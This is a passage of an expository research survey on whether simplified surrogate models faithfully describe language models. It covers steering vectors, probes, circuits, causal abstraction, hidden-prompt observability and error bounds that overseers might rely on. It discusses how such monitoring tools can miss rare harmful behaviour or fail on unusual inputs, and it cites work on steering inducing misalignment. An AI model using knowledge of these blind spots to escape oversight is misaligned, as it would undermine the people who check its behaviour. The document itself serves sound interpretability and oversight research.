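The hybrid models Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B gained less than 1%. Saka attributes this to the fixed-size blocks, which already adapt to the text in much the same way. The hybrids are also newer than the Qwen3 transformers, so other differences may contribute.

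Saka then tested whether the updated weights help a model answer questions about parts of a document that it can no longer see. RULER and BABILong ask for facts hidden in long texts, and the court task asks for the subject of a US Supreme Court opinion. Each score is the share of 100 items that the model answered correctly:

| Model and test | Whole document | Last 2,000 tokens | Last 2,000 tokens, updated weights |
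|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, RULER (4,000 tokens) | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, BABILong (16,000 tokens) | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, court opinions | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER (16,000 tokens) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B, BABILong (16,000 tokens) | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The updates recovered essentially nothing, although 100 items are too few to rule out a gain of a few points. Lack of space can't be the reason, because the matrices that the method can change contain 453 million numbers in Qwen3-8B, a related model. Saka concludes that a gradient step makes the document's vocabulary and style more likely but does not link a particular question to its answer. A state can be large enough to separate two pasts and still fail to do so if the update rule does not record the difference.

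Repeating the step 20 times did store individual facts, but mostly in the form the model had read them in. Qwen3.8-27B recalled all 100 facts when the question repeated the original wording. In the usual chat format it recalled 30%, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt. After Saka stored 30 facts in Qwen3-4B this way, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, partly because it stopped marking its final answers in the required format. These results come from one preprint and a deliberately simple method. Saka cites other work that reports better retrieval after training the whole model, on tens of billions of tokens, to use such updates.

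## What happens when prompts or tasks change

A surrogate with a large enough state can still fail on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. For example, the switching models of reasoning had an R² of about 0.7 on the model and task they came from, but averaged 0.36 on other model families. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of failure in transformers small enough to examine in detail.

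### Simplified transformers on new brackets and new code

The researchers trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The depth at any point is the number of open brackets, and it never exceeded 10 in training. The first layer of the trained network roughly computes the depth at each position, and the second uses that depth to find the matching bracket.

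Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. For the first two, they recorded its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings. The first method kept only the leading directions of these vectors, and the second sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. The third used no data and put all the attention on the token with the highest score. They left the rest of the network unchanged, so each simplified version could run on any string.

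On familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, a simplified version with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Because the familiar test strings were shorter than most training strings, the researchers also tested short strings with new patterns separately. The simplified versions tended to attend to a position whose depth was wrong by an even number, so they had kept the difference between odd and even depths but lost some finer detail.

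The version with all its attention on one token agreed with the original model on new patterns, but on strings nested more than 10 levels deep it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

The researchers then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap between languages was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. When the researchers kept 16 of 64 dimensions in one head, agreement on these names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.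 That head appears to copy by looking up earlier text, which requires precise matching. Gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. The question remains open for larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the "proxy fidelity problem" among the unsolved problems of interpretability.

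### Later tests

Later work found similar gaps in models with billions of parameters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) studied circuits, small sets of connections that researchers select as responsible for a task. To use a circuit as a surrogate, the researchers keep its connections and replace the activity in the rest of the model with activity from a contrasting prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

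In one study, a task gave the model a list of objects and the boxes they were in, then asked it to name the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first item in such lists scored 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across three models and four tasks, the study compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, the circuit found for each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

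The researchers also showed that a single circuit can combine several mechanisms without scoring low, so the score may not reveal the mixture. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of prompt and looked for a single circuit, the one they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes.

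Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are valid, using only strings on which two rules agree. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings such as ")(", where the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few one-layer models judged strings only by their first bracket.

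The researchers could often use a model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow on new ones. If a head consistently distinguished positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't, the model usually applied that rule to new strings. Internal measurements can therefore help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, even when every model is equally accurate on familiar ones.

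### Stronger pushes

A linear surrogate predicts that doubling a push doubles its effect. Nettasinghe and Joseph tested pushes of 0.01 to 0.5 in GPT-2, but engineers who steer a model's text may need stronger ones. Suppose a hidden state is (0, 5), an engineer adds a push to the first number, and the next step rescales the vector to length 1:

| Push | Linear prediction for the first number | True first number | True second number |
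|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The second number contains everything that came from the prompt, and the strongest push almost removes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same happens in a transformer if an engineer adds the steering vector to every token of the prompt. As the push grows, the logits approach values that depend on the vector but not on the prompt. The average loss on web text rises with the square of the push when the push is small, then levels off as it grows.

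Adding a steering vector at a few times a strength that works can make a model's text incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports tests on Qwen3.5-27B with vectors added at layers 0 to 15. At strength 1, all 313 answers passed a coherence test. At strength 3, 63 passed, and at strength 5, only 4 did.

The safe range also depends on the direction and the method. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) sets a separate limit for each direction, the highest tested strength at which at most 10% of the model's output is incoherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards compassion with one method lengthened answers from about 360 to 1,000 tokens at strengths of 4 and above. Two other methods did not lengthen them, and none of the three did when steering towards honesty.

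### New kinds of prompt

Even at moderate strength, a steering vector may have the wrong effect on many prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set covering a behaviour or attitude. They computed each vector from 250 examples and measured how far it moved the model's preference towards the intended answer on 500 others. The average effect was positive, but the preference moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

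These test questions came from the same sets as the examples, so the failures occurred without a change of subject. Braun and colleagues also computed vectors from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet worked about equally well on average. A vector that steers a behaviour is therefore not necessarily the model's single internal direction for it.

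Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, which an engineer can check before using a vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single added vector is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour, and cites earlier evidence that vectors work less well when the prompt format changes.

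How well steering works also depends on the type of behaviour, just as linear maps worked for many relations but almost never for the one between a company and its chief executive. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that steering was at least as good as prompting at producing personality traits, but much worse at imitating public figures. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

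Tools that only read hidden states have similar difficulties. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes, which are small classifiers applied to hidden states, struggled with long prompts and multi-turn conversations.

### Further training

Further training changes a model's weights, so a surrogate of the old model may not describe the new one. For example, the switching systems fitted to base models did worse on the reasoning-trained versions than systems fitted directly to those versions.

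Ordinary tests can miss such a change. Li and colleagues examined saved copies of their one-layer models from different points in training. Some went through phases of judging new strings by the first bracket, then later changed to counting. Accuracy on familiar strings was at least 99% throughout. A surrogate fitted to the earlier copy could have seemed just as accurate for the later one while giving the wrong answers for new strings. These changes happened during the original training, and fine-tuning a finished model may have different effects. A developer who updates a model would still need to repeat the tests on unfamiliar inputs.

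### When the average hides a rare failure

Suppose a model does something harmful on 100 of 100,000 prompts, and its developer wants a surrogate that predicts when. Here are two candidates:

| Surrogate | Agreement on 99,900 ordinary prompts | Agreement on 100 rare prompts | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| B | 99.5% | 95% | 99.5% |

A has the better average, but it predicts that the harmful behaviour never occurs. The developer could have made that prediction without a surrogate. B finds 95 of the 100 cases. Even if all its errors on ordinary prompts are false alarms, the developer has to check only about 600 prompts instead of 100,000.

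A random test could easily miss the problem with A. A sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of the rare ones, and a sample needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Common ways of simplifying a model also favour surrogates like A. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 or −1 equally often, and another is 1 on the rare prompts and 0 on all others. Their variances are 1 and about 0.001. If we keep only the first number, we preserve 99.9% of the variance but can no longer recognise the rare prompts. To explain their results, Friedman and colleagues similarly suggest that the leading directions may leave out features that are weak in familiar data but necessary for unfamiliar inputs.

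### Tests for a surrogate

*Position* (2026) argues that an explanation can create an illusion of understanding if researchers check it only on the kind of data they used to produce it. It proposes that explanations should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change its behaviour. A surrogate should meet similar requirements.

The test data should include whole tasks that were not used to fit the surrogate. If researchers split a set of prompts at random, both halves contain the same kinds of prompt. To find out whether a surrogate for the box task works on questions about the eighth item, they would have to leave all of those questions out of the fitting. They should also keep the surrogate unchanged during the test, because refitting it to each new task would not show whether the original fit still holds.

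Someone should also search for prompts on which the surrogate fails. Ladner and Althoff (2026) did this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* for transcoders and for sparse autoencoders, which are similar networks that reproduce a hidden state instead of the output of a feedforward step. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after small changes to a sentence, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If 14 of the 20 stay the same, this overlap is 14/26, or 0.54. Averaged across layers, the overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79 after they replaced one word with a synonym and between 0.13 and 0.54 after a full paraphrase, depending on the model and type of network.

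Some of this instability comes from the language model itself, whose most likely next token changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. A faithful surrogate should change when the model does, so the search should target prompts where the two disagree, not just those where the surrogate's output changes.

Interventions can reveal errors that passive observation would miss. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are always equal on the test prompts, and the model's score depends only on the first. A surrogate that uses the second instead fits perfectly, but it will wrongly predict no change if someone raises the first number alone. Researchers should also intervene on unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues made their models attend equally to all earlier tokens, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on new strings often changed substantially. The two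 effects had a correlation of only 0.24 across models.

Surrogates that claim to describe dynamics should also run for several steps on their own predictions, because they can leave their valid range even when the prompt is familiar. Take a system with the rule

next x = 1.1x − 0.1x³

and a surrogate that keeps only the first term. If x starts at 0.1, the surrogate's first prediction is off by 0.0001. After 10 steps, it gives 0.259 and the true value is 0.253. After 50 steps, it gives 11.7, while the true value has settled at 1.

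Researchers should report the largest error alongside the average, and separate scores for each class of input they care about. A search can show only that the worst error is at least as large as the largest one found. To get an upper limit, Ladner and Althoff enclosed many variations of a hidden state in a continuous region and used formal verification to bound the error everywhere in it. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the sparse autoencoder to take such bounds into account lowered the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. Their method cannot yet follow a set of prompts through an entire language model, so they used examples to build a separate region for each layer.

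## Whether an accurate small model makes a network a white box

Suppose someone builds a surrogate that stays accurate on new tasks, strong pushes and rare prompts. They might argue that the network is now a white box in the stronger sense, meaning that people can read its internals and also understand them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The surrogate predicts what the network does.
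2. It also predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internal state.
3. People can understand the surrogate's parts.
4. Therefore, people understand the network.

### Different models with the same predictions

The first premise says little about mechanism, because models that describe different mechanisms can make identical predictions. Take a surrogate with two numbers in its state:

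next p = 0.9p, next q = 0.5q, output = p + q

It describes two separate processes, one that fades slowly and one that fades quickly. We can also describe the system by the sum s = p + q and the difference d = p − q. The rules then become

next s = 0.7s + 0.2d, next d = 0.2s + 0.7d, output = s

Now there seem to be two quantities that feed into each other. If p and q both start at 1, both versions give the outputs 2, 1.4 and 1.06, and they agree at every later step. Interventions can't distinguish the two versions either, because raising p by 1 is the same as raising both s and d by 1.

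The same is true of any linear surrogate. If its update matrix is A, and T is any invertible matrix, then TAT⁻¹ is the update matrix of an equally accurate surrogate whose state is T times the old one. The two surrogates have the same input-output behaviour and the same eigenvalues, which are 0.9 and 0.5 in both versions above. The eigenvalues determine how quickly patterns in the state grow or fade, but not what those patterns represent.

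Even the eigenvalues depend on the choice of coordinates unless each step uses the same coordinates before and after. The 32-direction surrogate of GPT-2 uses different directions at each layer. Suppose two layers multiply a single number by 2 and then by 3. If we measure the number between the layers in units half as large, the factors become 4 and 1.5, although the total effect is still multiplication by 6.

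### What spectral identifiability recovers

Dhor and Chen avoid this problem by using the same list of measurements on both sides of a layer. They prove that the eigenvalues of the resulting linear model are identifiable, meaning that enough data will determine them. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it. They also prove that no method can make the error shrink faster.

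The proof assumes that each measurement's next value is a weighted sum of the present measurements and the inputs from attention. These inputs must vary in every direction and be uncorrelated with the state. The proof requires further technical conditions, such as limits on how often extreme values occur. Recovering the individual eigenvectors also requires clearly separated eigenvalues.

Real transformers satisfy these assumptions only approximately. If the current measurements do not exactly predict the next ones, some error remains no matter how much data one collects. The inputs are also correlated with the state. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, the strongest correlation between a combination of measurements and a combination of inputs was 0.82 to 0.96. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the inputs that can be predicted from the state, the eigenvalues changed by five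 to nine times the typical difference between estimates from two halves of the data.

The eigenvalues also depend on the choice of measurements. If the rule is next x = 0.9x, the measurements x and x² give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.81, while x and x³ give 0.9 and 0.729. Both surrogates are exact. Dhor and Chen call the eigenvalues a "model-intrinsic fingerprint", but their theorem applies to a network together with a particular set of measurements.

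Nobody knows the true eigenvalues for a pretrained model, so the check was to fit the linear model to separate halves of the data and compare the results. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the disagreement shrank at almost exactly the predicted rate as the data grew. In GPT-2 small, four times the data reduced it by only about a third. The guarantee for GPT-2 small is estimated to need about 10 million samples, and the fit used 400,000. Agreement between halves shows only that the procedure is repeatable, since a poor choice of measurements would bias both halves in the same way.

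One eigenvalue did have a clear meaning. Hidden states get longer with depth, and when the researchers added the logarithm of the length to the measurements, an eigenvalue close to the observed growth appeared in all three models. In GPT-2 small, for example, the eigenvalue was 1.14 and the observed growth was 1.11. But they could interpret it because they had chosen a measurement they already understood.

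### Internal states that the text does not reveal

Different internal states may also produce the same outputs, and a surrogate fitted only to outputs cannot tell them apart. Control engineers call a system observable if its outputs determine its internal state. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models are observable.

A user who has the weights and can see the whole context can compute every hidden state, because the text determines them all. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who doesn't know the starting text. After t generated tokens, the user knows the last t tokens in the model's context window, and eventually the generated text fills the window.

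The result fails if the provider adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the user can't see. It can also fail if a model feeds vectors back into its input instead of tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that some models of this kind have internal states that can't be determined from their outputs.

They tested hidden prompts on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. For each user prompt, they ran the model with 100 different single-token hidden prompts and compared up to 100 tokens of greedy output. The largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text contained about 35% of them in GPT-2 and about 20% in Llama 2. Hidden prompts in the same group still produced different internal trajectories. The researchers then optimised a user prompt to expose these differences in GPT-2's text, which reduced the largest group to about 1% of the hidden prompts tested. These percentages may not apply to real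 system prompts, which contain many sentences and probably affect the text more than one token does.

A surrogate fitted to the visible text would merge all the states in such a group. This causes errors only if a later question leads those states to produce different text. Liu and colleagues counted trajectories as different when the model's logits (its output scores) differed, even if the chosen tokens were the same, so a surrogate built from logits, such as an ISAN, could in principle tell these states apart.

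Even a perfect model of a network's logits can omit information an auditor wants. A surrogate for GPT-J's output would correctly predict that GPT-J repeats a false statement from the prompt, but it would not show that a relation map can often recover the correct fact from a hidden state.

### Causal abstraction and its limits

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test the second premise, which concerns interventions. Researchers propose an algorithm with named variables, then check whether changing part of the network's state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

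For example, a network receives two pairs of items and must output "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm checks each pair for a match and compares the two results. In the input 1, 1, 2, 3, only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". In the input 4, 5, 6, 6, the first pair does not match. If we run the algorithm on the first input but replace its result for the first pair with the one from the second input, neither pair counts as matching, and the output becomes "true".

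To test the network, researchers make the same swap in its hidden state and check whether its answer also becomes "true". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first need an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between the two runs, then convert the result back to the original coordinates. They usually allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

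Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed that restriction. They prove that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, if four further conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can.
- Different inputs have different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
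- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

An unrestricted map can do this because each hidden state identifies its input. The map can therefore compute the algorithm's variables from the input and store them in any coordinates. After a swap, it can output a hidden state that makes the rest of the network produce the required answer. The map does the computation, much as the readout did for the one-number surrogate that stored a whole text in its digits.

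The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the matching task, a reversible neural network used as the alignment map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. The nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. These models can't do the task, so a perfect score is not evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

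Linear maps gave more informative results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to 100% only at the end. This fits the idea that the model stores the variable along a linear direction. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the original task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

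The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. In the matching task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. In the language task, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with new names. A convincing test should therefore use new inputs, compare the result with that of an untrained network, and fix the permitted type of map in advance. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect that the network stores information linearly, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

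The 32-direction surrogate largely avoids this problem because a fixed procedure computes its linear map from the Jacobians. We can still conclude only a modest amount from its success with small pushes, since a surrogate that kept all directions would do as well on an untrained network. Dhor and Chen give formulas for the effects of activation patching and similar interventions in their linear model, but they have not yet checked these formulas against a real transformer.

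### Thirty-two directions without names

The third premise requires parts that people can understand. In the surrogate of GPT-2, only the concept direction at each layer has a name, such as toxicity. Replacing the other 31 directions with 31 different mixtures of them would not change any prediction, so the good fit is no reason to label any of them.

Even with unnamed directions, the surrogate can explain, for example, why a push at one layer changes the toxicity score more than the same push at another. An engineer can follow each push through the layers above and see which ones strengthen it. But the surrogate can't explain why GPT-2 gave a comment a high toxicity score in the first place, because it describes changes to a hidden state and not how the network produced that state. It also fails Byrnes's test, which is to explain why a model answers "apple" and not "banana".

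The directions that data can determine are not always the most useful for explaining a behaviour. Dhor and Chen compared two sets of directions on a task of choosing between two names. Removing the eight directions with the most variation reduced the language model's preference for the correct name by 60%. Removing eight directions from the eigenvectors of their linear model reduced it by 25%, which was still more than removing random directions did. They conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". The directions with the most variation are also unlabelled, so the experiment measures how much they affect the behaviour, not whether people can understand them.

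An explanation may not need named directions. Kelly argues in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* that the path a model takes while generating text is a separate level of explanation. At this level, we can study whether a model tends to stay in one mode of behaviour and how hard it is to move the model to another. Kelly proposes dividing the resistance to leaving a mode by the resistance to entering it. If one misleading message makes a chatbot adopt a false belief and it takes three corrections to reverse it, the ratio is 3.

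A surrogate that predicted this ratio would explain something useful about the chatbot, even if nobody could say what the numbers in its state represent. Kelly proposes this as an idea to test and says that existing evidence does not establish it. A simpler explanation for persistence is that the misleading message remains in the context and continues to affect each new token. Kelly's claim that existing accounts lack the concepts to pose such questions seems too strong, since anyone with access to the chatbot could count the corrections.

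Even if all three premises were true of a surrogate, the conclusion would apply only to the behaviour that the surrogate describes. For example, a complete account of how a push towards toxicity propagates through GPT-2 would not explain how the model handles grammar or retrieves the capital of France.

### Relying on a model without knowing its parts

Another objection is that the argument sets the wrong goal. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount without tracking individual molecules. Ships' captains use tide tables calculated with coefficients that come from past measurements at each harbour. Engineers routinely replace a detailed simulation with a model with a few variables, some of which have no physical name. They want to know how large the error can be and under what conditions, and that might be all an overseer of an AI system needs to know.

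Control theory offers error bounds of this kind. Suppose a stable linear model has Hankel singular values of 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.05, and an engineer drops the last two directions using a standard method, balanced truncation. The output error is then at most 2 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.3 times the size of the input, with both measured over the whole signal. The engineer doesn't need to know what any of the four directions represents.

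Dhor and Chen adapt this bound to transformers by accounting for which inputs actually occur. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the contributions from attention have 4,096 dimensions, but their variation is so uneven that it is equivalent to equal variation in only about 11 dimensions. Dhor and Chen estimate that this could make the bound at least ten times tighter.

The bound limits the difference between a small linear model and a larger linear model. The larger model's own error in describing the transformer adds to that difference, and nobody has a comparable bound for it. The bound requires every eigenvalue to be below 1 in size, but the eigenvalues for the growth of hidden states were above 1. Dhor and Chen suggest scaling the matrix down in such cases, which makes the bound looser. The bound also assumes inputs with the usual statistics, so it does not protect against someone who searches for unusual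 ones.

An overseer could use a bound on a surrogate's error without understanding the network's parts, if the bound covered the real network and every relevant input. For example, if the surrogate gives a harmful action a probability of 0.1%, and its error is at most 0.1 percentage points, the true probability is at most 0.2%. But the bound that Ladner and Althoff proved for GPT-2 covers a single layer, and no one appears to have proved a useful bound for a whole large language model.

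Without such a bound, knowing what the parts of a model represent helps people judge when to trust its predictions. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, so physicists expect it to fail when high pressure forces molecules close together. An engineer whose small model uses 32 unnamed directions can't foresee in this way which prompts will make the small model's predictions fail, and has to find them by testing.
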